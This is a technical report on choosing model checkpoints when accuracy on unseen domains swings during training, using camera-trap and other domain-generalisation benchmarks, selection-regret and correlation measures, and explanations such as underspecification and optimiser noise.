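# Choosing a model when accuracy on unseen domains swings during training

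## Training on some domains and deploying on another

Domain generalisation is the area of machine learning that studies how to train models for kinds of data missing from their training. A *domain* is a data distribution with a recognisable origin, such as sketches, or photographs from one camera location. The *source domains* supply the labelled training data, and the *target domain* is the unseen one where the model will be used. Most work compares training methods by their accuracy on the target. That accuracy can rise and fall by several points between nearby steps of a single training run, while accuracy on fresh data from the source domains hardly changes. Practitioners have to choose one version of the model from such a run, usually without target labels.

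### The camera at location L38

A camera trap is a camera in the wild that is triggered by heat or movement. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gathered images from twenty camera traps and found that a classifier trained at a few locations recognised animals poorly at others. The images are hard to classify even without a change of location. *WildIng* (2026), a paper on wildlife recognition, places them in the semi-arid desert and woodland of the south-western United States and mentions darkness, motion blur, and animals hidden by vegetation or too close to the lens. Each camera also has its own background, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, list backgrounds among the spurious cues that a model can learn instead of the object.

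Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, trained on three locations from this collection and tested on a fourth, L38. Their model was a ResNet-50, an image network with 25 million parameters, already trained on the ImageNet photographs. They repeated the run with different random seeds. For each run they plotted accuracy on unused photographs from the training locations, which changed smoothly, and accuracy at L38, which jumped up and down. They then ranked the saved versions of the model within each run by both accuracies and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for L38 was 0.12, with a standard error of 0.13, so knowing which version did best at the training locations gave almost no information about which did best at L38.

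The problem is less severe on some targets. On DomainNet, a much larger benchmark, Arpit and colleagues found that ranking the versions by either accuracy gave much the same order. At L38, the test curve became far steadier when they replaced the current weights with a running mean of the weights so far. But the difficulty at L38 arose with an ordinary network and an ordinary training method.

### The vocabulary of a training run

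That ordinary method is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Write f for the model, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th training example with its label, and ℓ for a loss that measures the error on one example. What one would like to make small is the expected loss over the whole distribution from which the examples come. Since nobody has the whole distribution, training minimises the average over the n examples in hand:

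(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

With several source domains, ERM pools their examples and adds no special term for the differences between them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a benchmark suite and protocol, largely to test whether methods designed for domain generalisation do better. They compared ERM with eight such methods under equal conditions, and none beat its average accuracy by more than a point. Those results date from 2020 and concern image networks of that time, but they explain why ERM is the usual baseline in this literature.

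Training changes a model's weights in thousands of small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. A *checkpoint* is the set of weights saved at one of these steps. Arpit and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps on most datasets and measured accuracy every 300 steps, which gave them fewer than twenty checkpoints to choose from per run. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved a checkpoint every 100 steps from step 0 to step 5,000, for a total of 51.

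To choose among checkpoints, the experimenter sets aside part of each source domain before training, commonly 20 per cent, and never trains on it. *Source validation* means choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on this held-out validation set. *Early stopping* is the older name for much the same thing. Strictly, it means halting training when validation accuracy stops improving, but in the experiments described here the run usually continues to its full length and the experimenter then returns to the best checkpoint.

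The phrase "held out" can mislead newcomers because the field uses it in two ways. The validation set consists of held-out *examples* from domains the model has trained on, whereas L38 is a held-out *domain*, with no photographs in the training set. Good accuracy on unused photographs from L100 is evidence that the model has not merely memorised its training photographs from L100, but it does not show whether the model will be accurate on photographs of another hillside taken from another angle.

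### How much of the target is in view

Several research problems share this vocabulary but differ in which data the developer may see. In standard domain generalisation, the developer has labelled data from two or more source domains and none from the target. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) allows one or more source domains and requires the source and target to share the same set of labels. For example, a model trained to tell coyotes from bobcats may have to do so at a new site, but it does not have to identify species missing from its training labels.

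Single-source domain generalisation is the harder version because there is only one source domain, so researchers can't compare domains to find what stays constant among them. They therefore tend to add variety through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. In *PEER pressure*, Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025) report that target accuracy fluctuates in this setting too, and that it tended to fluctuate more with methods that used stronger augmentation. They call this "mid-train OOD fluctuation", where OOD stands for out-of-distribution. This report uses *OOD fluctuation* for any rise or fall in target accuracy between checkpoints of one run, whether there are one or many source domains.

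Unsupervised domain adaptation is a different problem, because the developer has unlabelled data from the target domain during training and can fit the model to them. For the camera traps, these data would be photographs from L38 that nobody has labelled with the animals they show. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish the two problems by whether target inputs are allowed in training, since both end with a test on the target. An intermediate case also matters in practice. An operator may receive the first unlabelled photographs from a new camera after training has ended, too late to train on them but in time to use them in choosing a checkpoint.

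### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on OOD fluctuation comes from six image datasets. The first five are part of DomainBed, and their image counts are for the DomainBed versions.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | four photograph collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product pictures, real-world photographs | 65 | 15,588 |
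| TerraIncognita | camera locations L100, L38, L43, L46 | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |
| Digits | MNIST, SVHN, MNIST-M, SYNDIGIT, USPS | 10 | training uses 10,000 from MNIST |

Benchmarks differ in what changes between domains. In PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, it is mainly the style of depiction. VLCS contains only photographs, and its domains differ in who collected them and how. In TerraIncognita, the location changes. *WildIng* uses a version of TerraIncognita with 16 classes, so its accuracies are not directly comparable with those from DomainBed's 10-class version.

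An experiment on such a benchmark trains on all domains but one, tests on the hidden domain, and repeats this for each domain. TerraIncognita therefore gives four training problems, and the published score is normally the mean of the four. Arpit and colleagues trained six models for each hidden domain, with different seeds, settings and validation splits. DomainBed's protocol requires more training. It tries twenty random settings of the hyperparameters (learning rate, batch size and so on) for each method and hidden domain, and runs the whole study three times. It also specifies three ways to choose among the resulting models: source validation, cross-validation that leaves out one source domain at a time, and an "oracle" that uses labelled target data.

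Single-source experiments train on one domain and test on all the others. Cho and colleagues trained on the photographs in PACS, the real-world images in OfficeHome, the PASCAL VOC images in VLCS and the first 10,000 MNIST digits. Their accuracy on PACS therefore measures something different from accuracy on PACS in DomainBed, which trains on all the domains but one and tests on the one left out.

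Averaging accuracy over hidden domains also hides large differences between them. With ERM and source validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 97.8 per cent on the photographs in PACS and 77.9 on the cartoons. On DomainNet, accuracy ranged from 60.6 per cent for real photographs to 12.8 for quick drawings. On TerraIncognita, it ranged from 57.9 at camera location L43 to 37.6 at L46, with L38 at 42.5. Accuracy that is already near 100 per cent has little room to swing, so the choice of checkpoint matters far more on some hidden domains than on others.

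The same two researchers doubted whether all these datasets pose realistic problems. They said that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a small labelled set of cartoons. They would have preferred medical images from different hospitals, or driving in different cities. The objection applies less to TerraIncognita than to most of the others, because wildlife surveys do start at a few pilot locations and then move on to others. Researchers still use these datasets, and Liu and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita.

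### Three kinds of variation

Talk of "unstable" target accuracy can refer to any of three things, which call for different remedies.

The L38 curve shows swings *within a run*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three neighbouring checkpoints have source validation accuracies of 91.0, 91.2 and 91.1 per cent and target accuracies of 46, 40 and 45 per cent. Choosing by source validation accuracy selects the second checkpoint, whose target accuracy is six points below the best of the three. This difference in target accuracy between the best available checkpoint and the chosen one is the *selection regret*. It can't be inferred from the three source accuracies, and training for another few hundred steps might as easily raise the target accuracy as lower it.

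Target accuracy can also differ widely *between runs*, even if each run is perfectly steady, because of the random seed, the hyperparameters or the split between training and validation data. For ERM at L38, Arpit and colleagues report a mean of 43.3 ± 1.7 per cent across runs. They also compared separate runs at the same training step, on PACS and TerraIncognita, and found that source accuracy poorly predicted which run did better on the target. Averaging the weights within each run did not fix this. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) plots every model from a hyperparameter search on coloured digits. Choosing by validation accuracy missed models that did better on the test data, and the paper leaves the reason to future work. Each point in the plot is a mean over five seeds, so the result concerns the choice of hyperparameters,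 not jumps between checkpoints.

*Overfitting* is the third and most familiar kind. A model that trains too long begins to fit accidents of its training data, and its accuracy on new data steadily falls. If accuracy on the source validation set falls too, source validation solves the problem, because it selects an early checkpoint that remains the best however long training continues. Arpit and colleagues tested this by training on TerraIncognita for different lengths, from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and measuring the target accuracy of the checkpoint that source validation selected each time. With ordinary ERM, that accuracy fluctuated as training grew longer, whereas it should have improved or levelled off if overfitting were the only problem and source validation were a good guide.

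The test does not rule out overfitting alongside the swings. Target accuracy can also decline while source accuracy holds up, and source validation would miss that too. But a developer who had seen a steady decline on similar targets could train for less time, which wouldn't work for swings within a run because they have no consistent direction.

### One checkpoint, no target labels

A wildlife biologist with a new camera at L38 has to choose one model to install from a finished training run, using only the source accuracies. She can't plot how accuracy on the target domain changed during training, as an experimenter can in a benchmark, because she has no labels for the new camera's images.

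Liu and colleagues collected 540 runs from five training methods on three benchmarks. In 391 of them, or 72 per cent, more than one checkpoint had a source validation accuracy within half a percentage point of the run's best. Picking the highest figure in those runs means choosing among near-ties, on a criterion that may have little to do with the target domain.

They also prove that no rule based on source data alone can choose correctly for every possible target. Suppose two checkpoints disagree about one photograph, which the first labels a coyote and the second a bobcat. One target domain could contain only this photograph with "coyote" as the true label, and another could contain only this photograph with "bobcat" as the true label. The first checkpoint has perfect accuracy on the first target and zero accuracy on the second, and the reverse is true of the second checkpoint. Because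 the source data are identical in both cases, a deterministic rule must choose the same checkpoint both times and be wrong once. A rule that chooses at random can't be certain of being right both times.

A domain of one photograph is contrived, and the proof does not estimate how often a sensible rule fails on real domains. Liu and colleagues say that useful selection remains possible where the shift from source to target has some structure. But the proof does show that the biologist must assume something about how L38 resembles the other locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had argued in 2020 that model selection in general requires such an assumption, and that one cannot test it beforehand. The biologist must still install one checkpoint, and she has no labelled photographs from L38 to check it against.

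## Measuring how much target accuracy swings

Unlike the wildlife biologist, an experimenter using a benchmark has target labels and can track target accuracy throughout a training run. These labels are only for measuring accuracy, because if they also influence the training settings or the choice of checkpoint, the experiment no longer resembles the biologist's situation.

### Recording a trajectory

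The experimenter saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, tests each one on the source validation set and on a fixed set of target images, and records the two accuracies. These pairs, in order, are the *trajectory* of the run. The target set is fixed because otherwise some of the change in accuracy would come from the change of images. Storing each checkpoint's predicted class for every target image is also useful, because two checkpoints with similar accuracies can disagree about many of the images.

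Published studies differ considerably in how often they measure accuracy during a run. The intervals mentioned earlier were 100 and 300 steps, but Arpit and colleagues measured accuracy only every 1,000 steps on DomainNet, and Cho and colleagues measured it every ten epochs (passes through the training data). Measurements 1,000 steps apart can miss a dip that lasts 300 steps, so measured swings are comparable only between runs measured at similar intervals.

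The experimenter must also decide where in the run to start measuring swings. Source and target accuracy both rise steeply at first, and nobody would use a checkpoint from that phase. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, measured swings in language models' performance over only the last 20 per cent of checkpoints, from which developers usually choose. In a run with 51 checkpoints, that would be the last ten.

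### Five measures and an invented run

Let aₜ be the target accuracy and sₜ the source validation accuracy at checkpoint t, with t running from 1 to k over the part of the run under study. The *variance* is the average squared distance of target accuracy from its mean ā:

(1/k) Σₜ (aₜ − ā)².

Its unit is squared percentage points, so a variance of 9 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 points. *Mean total variation*, the measure that Nishida and colleagues used, is the average absolute change between consecutive checkpoints:

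(1/(k − 1)) Σₜ |aₜ₊₁ − aₜ|, with t from 1 to k − 1.

The *range* is the best target accuracy minus the worst:

maxₜ aₜ − minₜ aₜ.

The *within-run Spearman correlation* is the correlation between rankings that came to 0.12 at L38. Write dₜ for the difference between checkpoint t's rank by source accuracy and its rank by target accuracy. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σₜ dₜ² / (k(k² − 1)).

Where checkpoints tie, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. *RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing checkpoints for robots, follows this convention. *Selection regret* is

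maxₜ aₜ − a_c,

where c is the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy. If several share the highest value, Liu and colleagues take the earliest.

The following run is invented. Both accuracies are in per cent.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 70 | 78 | 83 | 86 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Target accuracy | 20 | 28 | 33 | 37 | 40 | 46 | 45 | 39 |

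The five measures come out as follows, first for the whole run and then for its second half.

| Measure | All eight checkpoints | Last four |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 67.0 | 9.25 |
| Mean total variation | 4.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Range | 26 points | 7 points |
| Spearman correlation | 0.83 | −0.40 |
| Selection regret | 7 points | 7 points |

Source validation selects checkpoint 8, which has a target accuracy of 39 per cent, although another checkpoint reaches 46 per cent. The correlation between source and target accuracy over the whole run is still high, at 0.83, because both rise through the first five checkpoints. Source accuracy puts 24 of the 28 pairs of checkpoints in the right order, but all four mistakes are among the last four checkpoints, where the choice is made. The correlation among these four is negative, although four checkpoints are too few to make much of the exact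 value.

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026), a study of adapting medical-image models to new data, uses both kinds of measure and attributes the loss from selection to scores that rank checkpoints poorly. That explanation is reasonable when the correlation is low, but a high correlation does not rule out a large loss. An experimenter who wants to know how much accuracy a selection rule loses should therefore compute the regret directly.

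Variance and mean total variation can also disagree. If the last four target accuracies came in the order 39, 40, 45, 46, the variance would still be 9.25, but mean total variation would fall from 4.3 to 2.3 points. Variance doesn't depend on the order of the checkpoints, so it is the same for a steady rise as for a swing through the same values. Mean total variation does depend on order, but a steady rise still adds to it. A run that rose in equal steps from 20 to 53 per cent would have the same mean total variation as the eight invented checkpoints, even though its accuracy never dropped. Leaving out the early climb reduces this problem for both measures.

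The interval between readings also matters. Someone who had saved only checkpoints 1, 3, 5 and 7 would have seen target accuracy rise smoothly from 20 to 33, 40 and 45, with no regret.

*RACE* also divides regret by the range, so that 0 means the best checkpoint in the run and 1 the worst. This makes it easier to compare tasks whose accuracy swings by very different amounts, but the result depends heavily on which checkpoints are included. In the invented run, the 7-point regret is 0.27 of the range over all eight checkpoints and 1.00 of the range over the last four. Including an untrained checkpoint from step 0 would make almost any selection rule look good.

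### How much of a swing is sampling error

Suppose a target test set has 1,000 images. Between one checkpoint and the next, the model corrects 60 of its errors and makes 40 new ones, so its accuracy on these images rises by 2 points. The experimenter usually wants to know whether accuracy would also rise on other images from the same target domain.

Since both checkpoints saw the same images, the calculation should use the change on each image. Give an image +1 if it became right, −1 if it became wrong and 0 otherwise. With n images, of which b became right and c became wrong, the mean change is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

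√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For b = 60, c = 40 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √99.6/1,000, or almost exactly 1 percentage point. The rise is therefore about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of images would give a larger standard error, about 2.2 points at accuracies near 45 per cent. The paired calculation is more precise because the 900 images whose results did not change cancel out. This advantage shrinks as more results change. If 260 images had become right and 240 wrong, accuracy would still have risen by 2 points, but the paired standard error would also have been 2.2 points. The experimenter cannot count these changes from the accuracies alone, so the individual predictions are worth keeping.

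Nishida and colleagues' second measure captures such turnover directly by averaging the dissimilarity between a model's outputs at consecutive checkpoints. For image classification, the dissimilarity could be the share of images whose predicted class changed. In the example with 60 and 40 images, that share is at least 10 per cent, and higher if some images moved from one wrong class to another. Unlike the other measures, this one requires no target labels.

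Most benchmark domains have more than 1,000 images. The four domains of PACS average about 2,500, and the four locations of TerraIncognita about 6,200. If a tenth of the images changed between right and wrong, the standard errors would be roughly 0.6 and 0.4 points. Sampling error that small cannot explain swings of five points or more, though it can explain many of the small ones. The formula assumes independent images, but camera traps often photograph the same animal several times in a row, so the true error on TerraIncognita is probably larger.

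Range and regret are especially sensitive to such noise because both use the best value in a list. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and their measured accuracies scatter independently around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than average, so a rule that picked any of them would show an average regret of about 1.5 points when the true regret is zero. This error grows with the number of checkpoints. One remedy is to find the best checkpoint on half of the target images and compute regret on the other half.

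Comparing two selection rules over many runs involves a different uncertainty. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 51 checkpoints are not 51 independent observations. Liu and colleagues calculate the difference between the two rules within each run, then randomly resample the runs 10,000 times to get a 95 per cent interval for the mean difference. They note that their intervals do not model the dependence between runs that share a seed.

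### Correlations within ordinary runs

Arpit and colleagues computed the within-run Spearman correlation for every hidden domain of five benchmarks. The figures below are for the unaveraged weights of a ResNet-50 trained with ERM. Averaging the weights during a run raises most of these correlations. The last column shows the unweighted mean over each benchmark's domains.

| Benchmark | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Mean |
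|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.03 (L46) | 0.30 (L43) | 0.17 |
| PACS | 0.09 (photos) | 0.31 (art) | 0.22 |
| VLCS | 0.17 (VOC2007) | 0.30 (LabelMe) | 0.24 |
| OfficeHome | 0.05 (art) | 0.61 (product pictures) | 0.35 |
| DomainNet | 0.65 (quick drawings) | 0.96 (clipart) | 0.84 |

L38's correlation of 0.12 was therefore not unusual. For nearly every target in four of the five benchmarks, source accuracy was a poor predictor of how checkpoints ranked. The main exception was the product pictures of OfficeHome. Some of the lowest correlations are indistinguishable from zero, as the standard error is 0.11 for both L46 and the art images of OfficeHome.

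DomainNet's higher correlation may come from the schedule of its runs. Arpit and colleagues trained on it for 15,000 steps, three times as long as on the other datasets, because its training loss was still high after 5,000. A model that is still learning its 345 classes will tend to improve on source and target together, which produces a high correlation, as in the invented run. The readings were also more than three times as far apart, so the model had more time to improve between them.

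The differences between the six DomainNet targets fit this explanation. Accuracy on a 345-class problem starts near zero, so a target's final accuracy is roughly how much its accuracy rose during training. ERM reached 63.4 per cent on clipart, with a correlation of 0.96, but only 13.8 per cent on quick drawings, with a correlation of 0.65. The other four targets fall between these two in both accuracy and correlation, and ranking the six by either measure gives the same order except for one swap.

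Sample size is another possible explanation. An average DomainNet domain has close to 98,000 images, so both accuracies contain very little sampling noise. When three PACS domains supply the training data, a 20 per cent validation set has about 1,500 images, and a single image changes its accuracy by 0.07 points. Once training has levelled off, differences this small can decide how checkpoints rank by source accuracy, and the correlation will be low even if target accuracy is fairly steady. Recomputing the DomainNet correlations on only the last few checkpoints would help separate the two explanations. If the correlations stayed near 0.9, the shared climb could not fully explain them.

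On PACS, a comparison by Liu and colleagues indicates that source accuracy helps little in choosing among a run's near-best checkpoints, which are the ones a developer actually has to choose from. Over 180 runs, the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy had a mean target accuracy of 80.73 per cent. A checkpoint drawn at random from those within half a point of the run's best source accuracy would have averaged 80.39 per cent, about a third of a point lower.

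### The best, the worst and the chosen checkpoint

Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021), in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, reported accuracies on PACS rather than correlations, which shows how many points target accuracy swings. They trained an Inception-ResNet, a larger image network than ResNet-50, with ERM on three domains and tested it on the fourth. Once the loss curve had levelled off, they recorded the worst and best target accuracy. They also recorded that of the checkpoint that did best on a validation set made up of 5 per cent of each source domain.

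| Unseen domain | Worst | Best | Chosen by source validation | Range | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 94.0 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Art | 78.7 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| Cartoons | 81.1 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Sketches | 65.0 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 20.1 | 1.9 |

Sketches had by far the largest range, but source validation chose a checkpoint within two points of the best. On cartoons the range was a third as large, but the regret was more than twice as large. The range is the most accuracy a developer could lose through an unlucky choice of checkpoint, and the regret is what was actually lost by using source validation. A wide range with little regret also appeared when Sivaprasad and colleagues withheld a different domain for each class, so that the model might train on photographs of dogs but not of horses. Target accuracy ranged from 66.3 to 79.4 per cent, and source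 validation chose a checkpoint with 79.1.

These figures need some caution because the table appears to rest on a single run for each domain. Validation accuracy was also measured after every training step, which makes unusually high or low readings more likely. The 65.0 per cent on sketches could be one brief dip. A mean total variation for the same runs would have shown whether accuracy kept falling that far.

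Regret can also change which training method looks better. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared source validation with oracle selection on the same 10,000-step runs, using phone-sensor data. In one test setting, the ResNet-SE-5 configuration scored 1.03 points below ERM when source validation chose the checkpoint and 2.80 points above it under oracle selection. For the study's more complex configuration, which has three added components, source validation recovered about 53 per cent of the gain available to the oracle in the same setting and 26 per cent in another. The oracle's figures are somewhat inflated because it chooses the highest of many noisy accuracies. Even so, the result suggests that choosing checkpoints by source validation still loses accuracy in recent work outside image recognition.

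### Fluctuation and distance on Digits

Cho and colleagues asked whether target accuracy swings more when a method is more accurate and when the target is farther from the source. They trained on MNIST digits and compared ERM with two methods that alter the training images. Random augmentation applies randomly chosen transformations, while PDEN learns to generate new variants during training. For each target, they computed the variance of accuracy across every tenth epoch. They also used optimal transport to measure the distance between datasets, which is roughly how much one labelled dataset must change to become the other. Each pair in the table below gives accuracy in per cent, then variance, and the last row gives the mean of the four cells above it.

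| Target | Distance from MNIST (thousands) | ERM | Random augmentation | PDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.46 | 27.83 / 4.76 | 57.76 / 2.51 | 62.21 / 3.58 |
| MNIST-M | 2.65 | 52.72 / 2.77 | 77.15 / 1.04 | 82.20 / 2.56 |
| SYNDIGIT | 2.75 | 39.65 / 1.72 | 73.65 / 1.05 | 69.39 / 2.36 |
| USPS | 0.92 | 76.94 / 0.32 | 87.94 / 1.49 | 85.26 / 3.48 |
| Mean | 2.45 | 49.29 / 2.39 | 74.13 / 1.52 | 74.77 / 3.00 |

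Cho and colleagues report an average variance of 1.33 for ERM, but the mean of the four ERM cells in their table is 2.39. They conclude from the averages that models with better target accuracy also fluctuate more. This pattern holds across the three methods with the reported 1.33 but not with 2.39, because random augmentation then has lower variance than ERM despite being about 25 points more accurate.

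Perhaps the average is right and one of the cells is wrong. A single cell would have to be 4.25 lower to bring the mean down to 1.33, and only the SVHN cell is large enough. Its variance would then be about 0.5. But SVHN is the target furthest from MNIST, so this correction would support the claim about accuracy but undermine the claim about distance, at least for ERM.

The comparison between the two augmentation methods does not depend on the doubtful figure. PDEN has a higher variance than random augmentation on all four targets, including SYNDIGIT and USPS, where PDEN is less accurate. Elaborate augmentation therefore seems a better explanation for the larger swings than higher accuracy. But two methods are weak evidence for either explanation, and variance over a whole run may include some of the initial rise in accuracy.

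A target's distance from the source only partly predicts how much its accuracy swings. For ERM, the furthest target has the largest variance and the nearest has the smallest. For PDEN, the variance on USPS, by far the nearest target, is almost equal to that on SVHN. For random augmentation, accuracy on USPS fluctuates more than accuracy on two targets that are nearly three times as far away. On PACS, with photographs as the source, variance increases with distance from art to cartoons to sketches for all four methods Cho and colleagues tested. On OfficeHome, the three targets are almost equally far from the source (19,290 to 20,630), but the variance for PDEN ranges from 2.17 on clipart to 10.63 on art.

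The printed OfficeHome averages also do not match the table's cells. The printed mean variance is 1.89 for random augmentation and 1.31 for PEER, the paper's proposed method, but the cells average 2.80 and 2.40 respectively. On the corrected means, PEER is still steadier than random augmentation, but by a smaller proportion, and its variance is higher on the art images.

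## Why the target moves when the source does not

Between neighbouring checkpoints, the target images stay the same and only the model's weights change. To explain the swings, we therefore need to know how a weight change can alter many predictions on the target but few on the source. Researchers have pointed to source data that don't constrain some of the weights, noise in the training steps, changing augmentation, and the shape of the loss surface. Gradually learning a shortcut can also hurt target accuracy, but this causes more of a decline than a swing.

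### Weights that the source data leave free

In a simple example, a linear classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and predicts a label y that is +1 or −1 equally often. It computes the score x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 when the score is positive. In the source data, x₁ = y and x₂ stays within 0.01 of zero. In the target data, x₁ = 0.5y and x₂ = 1. Here x₁ could represent the shape of an animal, and x₂ a kind of background that hardly appears in the training photographs but fills every photograph from the new camera.

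The score stays within 0.006 of y on the source for both values of w₂ in the table below, but on the target it is 0.5y + w₂.

| w₂ | Source accuracy | Target score if y = +1 | Target score if y = −1 | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 50% |

The source loss barely changes either. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), each source example has a loss of about 0.313, and moving w₂ from 0.4 to 0.6 changes it by at most about 0.0005.

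Target accuracy collapses abruptly because all target examples with the same label are identical. If the strength of x₁ varied evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the same change in w₂ would lower target accuracy from 87.5 to 62.5 per cent. The swing also depends on both differences between the domains. If x₁ had kept its full strength on the target, the score for y = −1 would be −0.4 at w₂ = 0.6, and the classifier would still classify those examples correctly. If x₂ had stayed near zero, changing w₂ would not affect target accuracy.

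D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. They contrast this with structural failure, where the wrong cue predicts the label in the source data. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Every well-trained model should use the ink and fail in the same way without it, whereas underspecification leads to models that fail in different ways. Structural failure alone would therefore keep target accuracy low but fairly steady during training.

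One of their examples comes from epidemic forecasting. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 1.2 with a D of 1 day. But under the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 1.5 per cent with the second. The fitting procedure can return either pair, depending on its starting values.

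In a second example, which uses real data, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of stand-ins. All the models did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their accuracy varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was 0.135, close to the 0.12 that Arpit and colleagues found within runs at L38.

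Checkpoints from one run share a history, unlike the genetic models, which were fitted separately. But like those models, the near-tied checkpoints late in a run do about equally well on the source. If underspecification explains the swings, neighbouring checkpoints should agree on almost all source images but disagree on many target images. The predictions that change may also mostly move towards the same class. In the linear example, raising w₂ pushes every target score towards +1, so the share of images assigned to that class jumps. An experimenter who has stored the predictions can check for both patterns.

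### Noise in the training steps

In the linear example, plain gradient descent would hardly move the free weight w₂, because each source example contributes a gradient of at most 0.0027 to it. But in real networks, one weight affects the response to many features, so a step that adjusts the response to common features also changes the response to rare ones.

The optimiser may matter too. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so a weight with tiny gradients can change nearly as much per step as other weights.

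Training also computes each step from a small batch of examples, so the gradient contains random error. With learning rate η, a step of plain gradient descent is

w ← w − η(g + ε),

where g is the gradient over all the source data and ε is the error due to the batch. Where the source loss curves steeply, g soon pulls a displaced weight back. In a free direction g is close to zero, and the errors accumulate. If they are independent with standard deviation σ, the weight will typically have wandered a distance of about ησ√T after T steps.

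Most of the evidence on this noise comes from comparing separate runs. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports results on PACS from three seeds per optimiser. Target accuracy ranged from 81.20 to 87.06 per cent with Adam, but only from 86.47 to 87.74 with momentum, a simpler optimiser that does not rescale each weight's gradient. This fits the account of Adam above, though three seeds is a small sample. On Amazon-WILDS, a collection of product reviews, changing the seed moved the result by about 1.3 points with either type of optimiser.

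The network matters as well. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) reports means and standard deviations over three seeds on PACS:

| Network | Source validation accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.46 ± 0.19 | 82.83 ± 1.32 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.49 ± 0.64 | 89.20 ± 0.52 |
| ConvNeXt-small | 97.69 ± 0.09 | 92.60 ± 0.15 |

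For ResNet-50, the spread on the target is seven times the spread on the source. For ResNet-152, the target spread is slightly smaller than the source spread, even though the two models have almost the same source accuracy. Domain shift therefore does not always produce a wide spread on the target.

Some of the variation between runs is only luck with a finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, derived a way to remove that part. Let V be the variance of the test error across runs, and let vᵢ be the variance across runs of the result on image i, counted as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. With n images, the estimated variance in error on the whole distribution is

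n/(n − 1) × (V − (1/n²) Σᵢ vᵢ).

The sum is the variance we would see if errors on different images were independent. The rest of the variance comes from images that tend to be misclassified in the same runs.

Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet with identical settings. The corrected standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet validation images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. The runs therefore differed very little in real quality on ordinary images, and about 7.6 times as much on sketches. Jordan wrote that the reason was unknown. Underspecification is one possible explanation, because a shift in a weight like w₂ changes the scores of all target images together, so their errors no longer cancel out.

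Even so, 0.257 points is small beside the swings on PACS or TerraIncognita. ImageNet has more than a million training images and PACS has about 10,000, which may leave many more weights unconstrained by the data on PACS. Training settings also matter. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the corrected variance rose about fivefold. That test involved no domain shift, but it shows that the learning rate can change how much models really differ, not just their luck with the test images.

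Changing only the order of the training examples can produce large differences in accuracy on unseen domains. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), networks learned to judge whether two shapes in an image were the same. They started from identical pretrained weights, so only the batches differed between seeds. In two of the configurations, one or two of the five seeds did much worse than the others on all three unfamiliar test sets.

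Training amplifies many kinds of small differences, not only those in example order. Jordan replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can make runs diverge as much as changing the seed does, although the result depended on the length of training. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable without making the chosen checkpoint any more reliable on the target.

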